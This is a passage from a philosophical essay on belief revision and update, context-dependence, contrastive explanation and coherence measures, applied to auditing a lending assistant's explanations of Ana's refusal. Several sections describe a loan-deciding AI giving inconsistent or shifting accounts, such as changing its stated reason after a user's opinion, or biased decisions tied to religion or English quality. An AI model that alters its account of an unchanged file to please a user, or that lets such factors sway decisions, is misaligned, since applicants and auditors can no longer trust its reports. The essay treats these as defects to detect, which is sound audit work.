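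Aravanis (2021) retells their best-known example in *Relevance in Belief Update*. Someone looks through a doorway into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. A robot then follows an instruction to put the book on the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise to do nothing. The observer now knows that the book is not on the table, but still can't tell whether the magazine is.

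AGM revision gives the wrong answer here. "The book is not on the table" is compatible with what the observer believed, so Inclusion and Vacuity require the observer to add it to those beliefs. Together with "either the book or the magazine", it implies that the magazine is on the table. But the magazine may have been on the floor to begin with, and moving the book would not have put it on the table. The same inference would be good if nobody had touched anything and a friend with better eyesight had reported that there was no book on the table.

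Update avoids the mistake by changing each possibility separately. Let $[K]$ be the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, and give each world $w$ its own ranking $\leq_w$, with $w$ itself at the top. The result of updating $K$ by $p$ is

$$[K \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min\nolimits_{\leq_w}\,[p].$$

For each world it considers possible, the agent finds the most plausible way for $p$ to have become true there, and it keeps all the results. If the book was on the table, both objects are now on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, it still is. The observer therefore has no view about where the magazine is, which is the correct result. Revision, by contrast, uses one ranking for the whole set of beliefs.

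Suppose that in April the assistant learns from a damaged file only that Ana has either a permanent contract or a guarantor, but not both. It then receives the message "Ana's contract is permanent". If the message describes April, she had no guarantor then, and any explanation that cited one was mistaken. If it describes a change in May, she may have had a guarantor in April and may still have one.

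In the original story, where the file said "fixed-term", the same message has different consequences for what the lender has already told Ana.

| | The contract was permanent all along | The employer changed it in May |
|---|---|---|
| "Her contract is fixed-term", from April | False, so the assistant should withdraw it | True of April, so it stands |
| The April refusal | Needs another look | Stands under the lender's rules |
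| Ana's decision to wait before reapplying | She never needed to wait | She was right to wait |
| A new application in June | Her contract is permanent | Her contract is permanent |

The last row is the same in both columns, so nobody can tell from the assistant's June statement whether it has revised or updated.

Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* compares how belief revision and belief update handle a surprise. A reasoner using revision concludes that an earlier belief was false, while one using update always attributes the surprise to something recent. If a database lists Table 7 in Office 1 and a new entry puts it in Office 2, a reasoner using update concludes that somebody moved the table.

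That second habit is suspiciously convenient for a lender, because an assistant that always updated would never have to admit a mistake about an applicant. If a contract had been permanent since 2019, the assistant would say it became permanent on the day the document arrived. An assistant that always revised would withdraw true explanations whenever someone's circumstances changed. A date on Ana's document will usually settle whether to update or revise, provided that the log records both when a fact held and when the system learned it.

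Update also can't repair a contradiction, because it works on the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, and no world fits contradictory beliefs. If the assistant has committed to both "fixed-term" and "permanent" for April, as in step 3, it must revise its beliefs before it can update them.

Like the revision postulates, the update postulates allow some silly results. Aravanis shows that some operators satisfy all of them and still move the magazine for no reason. The ranking for the world where only the book is on the table has to put that world first, but it can put "magazine on the table" second, ahead of "both on the floor". Aravanis prevents this by also requiring that a change to a world leave alone anything irrelevant to the new information. News about Ana's contract would then leave her savings unchanged. But a permanent contract may well bring a pay rise, so the requirement has to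 allow for the effects of a change. Aravanis discusses an adjusted version that does.

### Putting dates on sentences

Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed a simpler device, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The agent believes a pair $\langle p, t \rangle$, meaning that $p$ holds at time $t$, instead of a bare sentence $p$. With $F$ for "Ana's contract is fixed-term" and $P$ for "Ana's contract is permanent", step 5 contains $\langle F, \text{April} \rangle$ and $\langle P, \text{June} \rangle$, which are compatible. Step 4 adds $\langle P, \text{April} \rangle$, which contradicts $\langle F, \text{April} \rangle$.

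Consistency depends on the date a statement is about, not when it was made. If the assistant says in June that Ana has had a permanent contract since 2019, it contradicts what it said in April.

Friedman and Halpern conclude that the usual contrast between a static and a changing world is somewhat misleading. Revision needs propositions whose truth value doesn't change, and "the block is on the table at time 0" keeps its truth value even if someone later moves the block. They prove that if every sentence states the time it describes, update comes very close to satisfying the AGM requirements, falling short only because its ranking may leave some possibilities uncompared. So a good part of the difference between the two theories comes from the language they use, and an auditor who adds a time to every sentence can use one test of contradiction for both.

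Dates can also make real contradictions look consistent. "Fixed-term on 2 May" and "permanent on 3 May" are logically compatible, but something must have happened in between, and the auditor should ask what. This requires background knowledge about how facts change. A savings balance can change daily, a contract changes rarely and leaves a document when it does, and a date of birth never changes. Some changes are also irreversible, such as a death or a broken vase, and Friedman and Halpern note that neither revision nor update in its standard form can handle them. An assistant that reports a guarantor's death in March and the same guarantor's signature in May has contradicted itself, even though the dates differ.

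### Words that depend on who is speaking

In step 6, Ana applies to a second lender, whose rules ignore contract type. Suppose the same assistant works for both lenders. It tells the first lender's applicants, "We count fixed-term contracts against you", and the second lender's, "We do not count fixed-term contracts against you". The second sentence negates the first, but "we" refers to a different company in each.

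The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning for words like "I", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking, and this never varies. Its content is the person it refers to on a given occasion. When Mary and John both say "I am a philosopher", the sentence has one character but two contents, so Mary may be right while John is wrong.

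Kaplan's *On the Logic of Demonstratives* shows how to remove this dependence on context. When Kaplan said "I was insulted yesterday" on 21 April 1973, the sentence had roughly the content of "David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973", which stays the same no matter who says it or when. An auditor can do the same for "we", "today" and "the current rules" by looking up the lender and the date.

"That" is harder to interpret. If the assistant mentions Ana's contract and savings and then adds "that was the deciding factor", the date and the speaker don't settle what "that" refers to. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention does, but it isn't clear that a language model has intentions. Howard Wettstein's account is more useful here because it is based on the cues that an attentive listener would reasonably take the speaker to be relying on. If those cues leave two readings open, the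 auditor shouldn't choose the one that avoids a conflict. Ana faced the same ambiguity when she read the letter, and it is a fault in itself.

### Generalisations and standards

"Every student has a pencil" means every student in the class when a first-grade teacher says it, and everyone taking the exam when the supervisor of a college exam says it. Similarly, the assistant might write "every applicant has a guarantor" in a report on student loans and "not every applicant has a guarantor" in a report on the whole loan book. Both can be true, because the first generalisation covers only the students. Other applicants fall outside it, whereas a penguin is a bird and so is an exception within the generalisation about birds.

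Some philosophers, including Kent Bach and Scott Soames, deny that the content of the sentence itself changes. On their view, "every student" always means every student in the universe, and the teacher uses a false sentence to assert something narrower and true. This makes less difference to an audit than one might expect, because the lender commits itself to what it told Ana when it states a reason. But software that compares sentences word for word is a risk, because it would find a contradiction between the two reports on either view.

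The standard for applying a word can also change with the context. Susan, a philosopher and professional basketball player, may be tall for a philosopher but not for a basketball player. Similarly, the assistant can truthfully tell Ana that her income is high when the question is about a small personal loan, and that it is not high when the question is about a mortgage.

"Know" is more controversial. Many people give different answers in different settings when asked whether John knows that the bank will be open on Saturday, although the facts about John are the same. Some philosophers conclude that the standard for knowing has changed. Suppose the assistant tells a clerk drafting a letter, "We know that her contract is fixed-term", because her file lists it that way. It then tells a fraud investigator, "We don't know that her contract is fixed-term", because nobody has asked the employer.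 The evidence is the same, but the investigator needs more. The assistant would do better to describe the evidence both times, since a reader of the log may not know which standard applied.

### What a why-question leaves unsaid

Ana could ask why the assistant declined her and receive two answers that flatly disagree:

- "Because of your contract, not your savings."
- "Because of your savings, not your contract."

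Both explanations can be right. David's savings are as small as Ana's, but he has a permanent contract, and the assistant referred his application to a human. Ana's fixed-term contract therefore explains why the assistant refused her application rather than referring it. Ben has a fixed-term contract too, but he has large savings, and the assistant approved him, so Ana's small savings explain why she was refused rather than approved.

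Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, builds a theory of explanation on this observation, which he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson from 1974. A why-question has the form "why $p$, in contrast to the other members of $X$?", where $X$ is a set of alternatives that speakers usually leave unstated. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her children, has developed paresis, a disease that affects a small share of people with untreated syphilis. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if someone asks why he, alone among the members of his country club, developed paresis, and all of them had untreated syphilis, there is no answer, because the infection doesn't distinguish him from the others.

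It is harder to say what makes an answer favour one alternative. Hansson suggested that an answer $A$ is good if it makes $p$ more probable than the alternatives are on average:

$$P(p \mid A) > \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} P(x \mid A).$$

Van Fraassen objects that vitamin C would then explain recovery from a cold even if it had no effect, because almost everyone who takes it recovers. The same problem arises with a lender that declines 95 percent of applicants every day of the week. Given a Tuesday application, refusal is 95 percent likely and approval 5 percent likely, so "Because you applied on a Tuesday" passes easily. Requiring the answer to raise the probability of refusal would rule out Tuesday, but it would still admit a printed refusal letter, which raises the probability almost to certainty even though it isn't why the assistant declined her.

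Relevance therefore needs a separate condition, and van Fraassen thinks that what counts as relevant also varies with the context. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a fatal road accident. A doctor may give the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brakeblock, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the corner. These explanations don't contradict each other, but van Fraassen points out that one can't simply add them together. The planner treats the faulty brakes as given and asks what else could have prevented the accident, while the carriage-builder treats the shrubs as given.

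An auditor can use this to check contrastive explanations. If Ana's savings explain why she didn't get Ben's result, an application with her contract and Ben's savings should be approved. If her contract explains why she didn't get David's result, an application with her savings and his contract should go to a human. An assistant that gives both explanations has made two testable predictions about different files.

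### Translating before testing for contradiction

In every case, the formal remedy is for the auditor to translate each explanation into the proposition it expressed in its context before testing the two for contradiction. The translation states the date, the speaker, the group, the standard and the contrast. For example, "We declined her because her contract is fixed-term" might become "In April 2026, the first lender declined Ana rather than referring her to a human, because her contract was then fixed-term".

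If $\tau(r)$ stands for what the stated reason in record $r$ asserts after translation, a set $R$ of records is consistent when

$$\bot \notin Cn\Big(K \cup \bigcup_{r \in R} \tau(r)\Big).$$

The original definition applied only to records from the same context, but this one applies to the whole log because the propositions now include the differences in context.

The translator is the weak point, because they can nearly always think of a context that would remove an apparent contradiction. An easy precaution is to translate each explanation without looking at the one it seems to conflict with. The translator must work from the record alone and, if it doesn't show which contrast or standard applied, leave that open in the translation.

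### Whether context can excuse anything

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon similarly objected that if context decides what is relevant, as in van Fraassen's theory, almost anything can explain almost anything. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, make astral influence the relevant relation, and accept the positions of the planets as the answer.

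Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science limits which factors can be relevant, and people's interests only narrow that set further. Astrology isn't accepted science, so the right response is to reject the question about Kennedy.

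The reply seems correct as a reading of van Fraassen, but it relies on whatever the community accepts. Lloyd and Anderson acknowledge this when they say that someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence ought not to reject the question. A lender has the advantage of written rules, but the disadvantage of having written them itself. Three conditions would stop the lender from using context as an all-purpose excuse.

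1. **The factor can be stated in advance.** A person who knows the contexts but hasn't seen the answers should be able to say which explanations will differ. The lender doesn't have to foresee every such factor. But if it says that April's explanations used a stricter standard because the financial year was ending, and nobody could have worked that out from the April records, it has probably made the standard up afterwards.
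2. **The factor is relevant to the question.** It should affect what is true, what the words mean, what the person asked, or which rules apply.
3. **The factor has the same effect in other cases.** If the second lender's rules explain why Ana's contract is missing from one explanation, contract type should be missing from that lender's other explanations too.

Step 6 meets all three conditions. Anyone can read the second lender's rules beforehand, the rules plainly bear on why it made a decision, and they apply to everyone. Meeting them doesn't show that the rules are fair. A lender could announce a stricter standard for certain postcodes and apply it without exception, and its explanations would differ for a reason anyone could predict. No test of consistency can determine whether postcodes should matter in lending.

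### Wording and order

Extensionality, the postulate that logically equivalent information should have the same effect, is a little too strict for real sentences, because rewording a file or a question can matter. "Why did you turn me down instead of asking for more documents?" and "Why did you turn me down?" may call for different answers, because only the first includes a contrast. Describing a contract as "temporary" instead of "fixed-term" may suggest agency work. A fair test uses rewordings that competent readers agree do not change the facts or the question. The versions of the dementia dilemma that Nokhiz and colleagues compared would not qualify, because the question in one was about lying and in another about telling the truth.

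The quality of an applicant's English swayed some of the loan decisions that Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues studied, but it is much harder to defend as a factor. It has no obvious bearing on whether someone will repay a loan, and a lender that believed it did would have to state that belief.

Order matters when it carries information. A later bank statement replaces an earlier one, so shuffling undated statements could reasonably change the answer, but shuffling two documents with clear dates should not. The assistant should also correctly identify the larger of X and Y whether someone asks if X is larger than Y or if Y is larger than X.

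The third condition alone wouldn't catch the lean towards "yes" or "no" that Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found with such reversed questions, because it is steady across cases and researchers can predict it once they have measured it. The lean is still a defect, because the form of a question doesn't change the facts.

### Opinions and personas

In step 7, a user resubmits Ana's file and adds that her income looks too low. The assistant declines her again, but now "because her income is too low". An audit that compared only the decisions would find nothing wrong.

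The user's opinion could be relevant. Friedman and Halpern point out that revision and update both assume an agent learns nothing from an observation beyond its content, although we learn more from most observations. A trekker in Nepal who sees that it is raining in Boston also learns that there is cable television in Nepal. A remark from a caseworker who has seen Ana's payslips might indicate that the figure in the file is out of date. If so, the assistant should give that as its reason. A remark from someone who has seen only the file adds nothing to what the file already shows.

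Both explanations may also be true. Ana's contract and her income may both have counted against her, and the user's remark may have made income the natural thing to mention. To check this, the auditor can ask in both conversations whether the contract counted against her and whether a higher income would have been enough to change the result. If the answers match, the assistant has only chosen a different part of the same explanation. If it said in April that her income was fine and now says that it was decisive, the user's remark has changed the assistant's account of an unchanged file, and step 7 is a defect.

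Adding the opposite opinion makes a useful comparison. Suppose the auditor runs each version of the conversation 50 times. The assistant cites the contract in 46 runs with no opinion, in 45 when the user says that Ana's income looks comfortable, and in 12 when the user says that it looks too low. The drop from 46 to 12 is 68 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{50} + \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

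or about 7 points. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. The drop still doesn't show whether the assistant changed its account or only its emphasis, which is why the auditor needs the two questions as well.

Influences on decisions can be much smaller than this. The religious bias in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions was only 3.7 percentage points. If a lender approves about half its applicants, comparing 50 applications that mention a minority religion with 50 unrelated ones that don't would give a standard error of 10 points, which is too large to detect the bias. Reducing the standard error to half the bias would take about 1,460 applications in each group. Comparing the same applications with and without the mention of religion normally takes fewer, because other differences between applicants cancel out.

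An assigned persona is an instruction to answer as a particular character, such as "a cautious credit officer" or "a friendly debt adviser". It can properly change the vocabulary, the amount of detail and the contrast. The adviser may focus on what Ana could change before she applies again, while the officer explains which rule she failed. The persona can even change the decision if the lender uses "cautious" to mean a stricter threshold, though the lender would do better to write the threshold down. Both characters should agree on what Ana's file contained in April and what led to the refusal.

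Fiction is different, because people who discuss a story temporarily accept the world it describes. In van Fraassen's example, someone discussing a Renoir film can correctly say that the hero didn't really seduce the heroine, since a kiss was momentous enough in that setting. If a user asks the assistant to play a crooked banker in a story about a woman called Ana, what the banker says about her contract doesn't commit the assistant to anything about the real Ana. This excuse applies only when everyone involved knows that it is a story, so the lender can't use it for a letter that Ana had every reason to take seriously.

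## Coherence and whether it indicates truth

Explanations are coherent when they support each other, which requires more than consistency. "Ana's contract is fixed-term", "Ben has a guarantor" and "Carla applied in March" are consistent because they can all be true, but none of them is a reason to believe the others. "Ana's contract ends in June", "her employer is closing the site where she works" and "she is looking for a new job" are also coherent, because anyone who believed two of them would find the third easier to believe.

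"Coherence" has other meanings. Amgoud and colleagues used it as the name for the compatibility axiom, and people who study credences call them coherent when they obey the laws of probability. A model could obey those laws perfectly even if its beliefs were all unconnected. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilistic sense and reports that at most 0.21 percent of the measured pairs of probability estimates were exactly coherent, though most needed only modest adjustments to become so.

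### What coherence adds to consistency

In 1934 the philosopher A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest. This is too strict, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* shows: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. These beliefs are plainly coherent, but none follows logically from the other two. In 1946 C. I. Lewis required only that the rest of the set make each belief more probable.

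Laurence BonJour's account of 1985 is richer. It has five conditions:

1. A coherent system of beliefs is logically consistent.
2. It is also probabilistically consistent to a high degree, so it rarely contains both a claim and the belief that the claim is very unlikely.
3. Its beliefs support one another through many strong inferences.
4. It does not fall apart into groups of beliefs with few connections between them.
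5. It contains few unexplained anomalies.

Consistency is only the first condition for coherence. Suppose the assistant declines an applicant who has a permanent contract, a high income and large savings. The refusal doesn't contradict these facts, but it is an anomaly until the assistant adds that she has missed six loan payments.

BonJour gives no rule for weighing the conditions against each other, so it is unclear whether a record with many connections and many anomalies is more coherent than one with few of either. The third condition also favours large systems, because 200 explanations offer more possible connections than 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

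Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is closer to a working procedure. It has seven principles:

| Principle | What it says |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first. |
| Explanation | A hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with any hypotheses that help it do so. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker the coherence. |
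| Analogy | Similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere. |
| Data priority | Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. |
| Contradiction | Contradictory propositions "incohere", meaning that they resist fitting together. |
| Competition | Two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless they are explanatorily connected. |
| Acceptance | How acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with the rest. |

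The task is to sort the propositions into accepted and rejected. Propositions that cohere should go on the same side, and those that conflict should go on opposite sides. The best sorting meets as many of these requirements as possible. Suppose Ana's file says "fixed-term" and a letter from her employer says "permanent". One story is that the contract is permanent and a careless clerk filled in the file. The other is that it is fixed-term and somebody forged the letter. Each story uses two hypotheses to explain two documents, so they are equally coherent. If the same clerk turns out to have made a mistake in Ben's file, carelessness explains that too, which makes the first story more coherent.

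Thagard's basic relations each hold between two propositions, so they cannot directly represent a conflict among three statements when any two are compatible, as with the statements about Ben's contract and income. Thagard reports methods for converting larger conflicts into pairwise ones.

### Two measures that disagree

Other philosophers have tried to express coherence as a number. Tomoji Shogenji's measure compares how often two statements are true together with how often they would be if they were unrelated:

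$$C_S(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

A value above 1 means that each statement makes the other more probable. The overlap measure, which David Glass and Erik Olsson proposed independently in 2002, asks how much of the probability that at least one statement is true belongs to cases where both are:

$$C_O(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)}$$

The two measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. Suppose 20 percent of applicants work for a firm that is cutting jobs, 20 percent have a contract that ends within a year, and 10 percent fit both descriptions. Suppose also that 80 percent earn a salary, 80 percent rent their home, and 75 percent do both.

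| Pair | $P(A)$ | $P(B)$ | $P(A \wedge B)$ | Shogenji | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts, short contract | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Salary, rented home | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.88 |

Learning that an applicant's firm is cutting jobs raises the chance of a short contract from 20 to 50 percent, but only a third of the applicants who fit at least one description fit both. In the second pair, learning one fact raises the chance of the other only from 80 to 94 percent, but most people who fit either description fit both. Olsson holds that the overlap measure captures how far statements agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking the agreement is.

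Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, argue that pure overlap gives the wrong answer when two facts tend to exclude each other. In their example, Mr A and Ms B will each probably go to a party, but B is less likely to go if A does. Neither is likely to go to a second party, but B is much more likely to go if A does. The reports "A went" and "B went" fit together better at the second party. Hartmann and Trpin's figures give a higher overlap at the first party (0.55, against 0.26 at the second), while Shogenji's measure is higher at the second (3.57, against 0.95 at the first). They propose dividing the overlap by what it would be if the statements were independent. For the two pairs in the table, this gives 3.0 and 1.32, the same order as Shogenji's.

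Another defect of the simple overlap measure is that adding a statement can never raise the score. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit together badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, but the score still can't go up. More elaborate versions avoid this by comparing parts of the set with each other, but one of them needs 28,501 overlap calculations for ten statements and about 1.7 billion for twenty.

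### Whether a system can owe any degree of coherence

An auditor who wanted to require coherence would have to choose a measure and a minimum score. A minimum of 0.5 on the overlap measure would fail the first pair in the table and pass the second. A minimum of 2 on Shogenji's measure would do the reverse, and nothing about lending shows which requirement is right.

A better measure wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that many true statements are unrelated. If Ana's contract is no evidence about Ben's savings, correct statements about the two score exactly 1 on Shogenji's measure, the value for unrelated facts. A lender with 200 unrelated applicants should have many such facts in its records. An assistant under pressure to raise its score could invent connections or leave out surprising facts. Having a high income and no savings is a little unusual, but an explanation should not score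 lower for mentioning both.

Coherence is also easy to produce. If an assistant makes one claim about Ana in five different wordings, she learns nothing new from the repetition, but the five statements score the maximum on the overlap measure. If the claim had a prior probability of 0.2, they score $1/0.2^4 = 625$ on Shogenji's measure.

So it seems fair to require only that a record as a whole be consistent. The reason given in a single explanation must also count in favour of the answer, but that follows from the meaning of "because" rather than from a general duty to be coherent. Anomalies are still worth questioning. If an assistant declines someone with a good income, large savings and a permanent contract, it should be able to say why. If it can't, the fault is the missing reason, which can be found without a coherence score.

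### From fitting together to being true

Coherence could still be worth looking for as a sign of truth. Coherentists go further and hold that beliefs are justified by cohering with other beliefs. Foundationalists disagree because they think some beliefs, perhaps those based directly on perception, need no support from other beliefs.

The dispute grew out of an old puzzle. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason is itself a belief, the chain of reasons either never ends or goes in a circle. BonJour replied that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by being part of that system rather than by its place in a chain.

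Critics answer that a system of beliefs can be coherent without any connection to reality. Many coherent systems could also be incompatible with one another. The assistant could write one coherent account in which Ana's contract is fixed-term and another in which it is permanent, and coherence alone would favour neither. Most coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs close to experience, as Thagard does with the principle of data priority. That moves them towards weak foundationalism, in which coherence strengthens beliefs that already have some support.

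### Ten suspects and two witnesses

Lewis argues for the value of coherence using the example of witnesses who are not very reliable but independently tell the same story. A single report may be weak evidence, but agreement is much stronger evidence because independent witnesses who were wrong would probably be wrong in different ways.

Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, uses a case with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. To put numbers on Lewis's argument, suppose that each witness names the right person 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If Smith is guilty, the chance that a witness names Smith is 0.4. If Smith is innocent, it is $0.6/9 \approx 0.067$, which is six times lower. After one report naming Smith, the probability of guilt is

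$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.067} = 0.4.$$

After two independent reports, it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4^2}{0.1 \times 0.4^2 + 0.9 \times 0.067^2} = 0.8.$$

A third takes it to 0.96. Witnesses who are wrong more often than right have produced something close to certainty.

The argument depends on the witnesses being independent. If the second witness only repeats what the first said, the probability of guilt stays at 0.4. If there is an even chance that the second copied the first, two matching reports raise the probability only to 0.47.

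Each witness must also have some credibility alone. If witnesses are right 10 percent of the time, they do no better than picking a name at random, and the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1 however many of them name him. If they are right 5 percent of the time, their agreement makes his guilt less likely.

BonJour disagreed with Lewis about credibility and thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses could create it from nothing. In the language of probability, Lewis was right, as Michael Huemer argued in 1997 and Olsson proved more generally in 2002. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports that $A$ is true. If the first report is worthless alone, $P(A \mid E_1) = P(A)$, which means that the witness is equally likely to make it whether or not $A$ is true. The same goes for the second. If neither report influences the other, the chance of getting both is the product of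 the two separate chances, so it too is the same whether or not $A$ is true. Therefore

$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A).$$

A witness who is equally likely to be a perfect truth-teller or a perfect liar still provides evidence. Such a witness is right half the time, and a liar has nine wrong suspects to choose from, so one report that Smith is guilty raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5. BonJour makes the understandable mistake of thinking that such a witness has no credibility. Roche points out that a worthless witness in this case must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

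Roche uses this to defend coherentism, arguing that a fair test of the theory assumes we don't know whether our ways of forming beliefs are reliable, rather than that they are probably unreliable. That seems a reasonable reading of BonJour, but it gives each belief a fair amount of credibility from the start, which is close to what Lewis wanted. Huemer later proposed weaker definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. Under these definitions, agreement can create support where there was none, but nobody has shown that it always does.

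### More coherent but less probable

Lewis's argument shows that agreement between good witnesses is evidence, but not that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true. Two proofs show that no measure of coherence can guarantee this in general, even if the witnesses are independent and each is somewhat credible.

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006), the sources are independent and equally reliable, though not perfect. Four further assumptions sound harmless:

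- Coherence applies to sets of statements of any size.
- It depends only on how probable the statements are, alone and in combination.
- Any two sets can be compared.
- The more coherent set deserves more confidence, other things being equal.

These four cannot all hold. Let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the statements are false. Reliability $r$ runs from 0 for a source that is no better than a coin toss to 1 for a perfect one. Once independent sources have reported three statements, the probability that all three are true is

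$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1(1-r) + a_2(1-r)^2 + a_3(1-r)^3}.$$

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets that are equally probable at the start:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if $r = 0.9$ | All true, if $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Reliable sources hardly ever make two or three mistakes together, so the main risk with them is a single false statement, which is more likely in the first set. Unreliable sources can easily make two mistakes, which lowers the second set's probability more. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable than the other at some level of reliability.

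Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar result from a simpler case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Each witness is fully reliable with probability $r$. Otherwise the witness is useless, and makes the statement with a probability equal to its prior probability $h$, whether or not it is true. After both reports, the probability that the statement is true is

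$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}.$$

Suppose the two witnesses name the same suspect, either out of ten or out of three.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Ten suspects ($h = 0.1$) | Three suspects ($h \approx 0.33$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With poor witnesses, the agreement is probably luck, and the case with fewer suspects ends up more probable because its prior was higher. With decent witnesses, agreement on one name out of ten is so unlikely to be luck that it is strong evidence of their reliability. But a measure of coherence depends only on $h$. Shogenji's measure gives 10 for ten suspects and 3 for three, so it ranks the wrong case higher in the first row. Olsson proves that any measure that distinguishes between cases like these is wrong at some level of reliability. The overlap measure avoids this only because it gives every case of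 full agreement a score of 1, so it can't show which case is more probable.

Bovens and Hartmann's proof holds fixed both the reliability and the prior probability of the whole set, while Olsson's lets the prior vary because some measures of coherence depend on it. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, replies to Bovens and Hartmann that other choices of what to hold fixed are just as plausible, and that some of them avoid the result. But holding enough fixed risks making coherence track truth by definition.

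Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that any two sets can be compared. Olsson, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that a measure could instead assign their two sets equal coherence. Whether that works depends on how one states the fourth assumption. It doesn't work if equally coherent sets should also be equally probable, because the two sets have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.65.

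Even if the proofs are correct, coherence could still indicate truth in most cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures. *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* (Shogenji, 2007) attributes the apparent link between coherence and truth to the evidence for the individual statements. On this account, higher coherence is a sign that this evidence is stronger, but coherence itself does not make the statements more likely to be true.

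Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can separate sets of true statements from sets that contain a falsehood. They generated random sets of two to seven statements and scored them with four overlap measures. All four did better than chance, and their own measure was among the best. But because false stories such as fairy tales can also be coherent, they gave each statement its own piece of true evidence that made it more probable. Their result therefore supports using coherence where every statement already has some connection with the facts, which fits well with Shogenji's explanation.

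In general, how far to trust a coherent story seems to depend on how good its sources are, which can't be judged from the story alone. Thagard's theory might seem to avoid this limit because it doesn't use probabilities. Ted Poston has argued that explanatory coherence can create support in a way the probability models rule out. Olsson doubts that changing the framework helps, since Thagard's own comparison suggests that one can translate between his theory and the probability models.

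### Many explanations from one set of weights

Both proofs assume independent witnesses. An assistant's explanations all come from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. So the explanations don't meet the conditions for agreement to be good evidence, let alone the conditions for ranking sets by coherence.

Within a single conversation, the assistant can read its earlier explanations, so a second explanation that matches the first may be little more than a copy. Olsson notes that coherence is worthless as evidence when witnesses have adjusted their accounts to match, and Bovens and Hartmann treat sources that act in unison as a single source.

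Separate conversations prevent direct copying, but the explanations still depend on the same weights and the same file on Ana, including any mistake a clerk made in it. If the assistant tends to misread a certain kind of contract, it will tend to do so each time. Repeated runs average out the randomness in its word choice, so fifty matching runs are good evidence of what the assistant usually says, and perhaps of the state of the assistant itself, but they are not much better evidence about Ana's contract than one run.

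Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much shared mistakes matter. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept it with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The formula also applies to two runs of one assistant. Suppose half of all contracts are fixed-term, and the assistant classifies either kind correctly 90 percent of the time. If both runs output "fixed-term" and their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 98.8 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 94 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 90 percent, the same as for a single run.

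Asking a different model helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. That pair was extreme, but more accurate models generally agreed more in their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weaker models lower the accuracy of such a vote, but most of their mistakes would have cancelled out if those mistakes had been independent.

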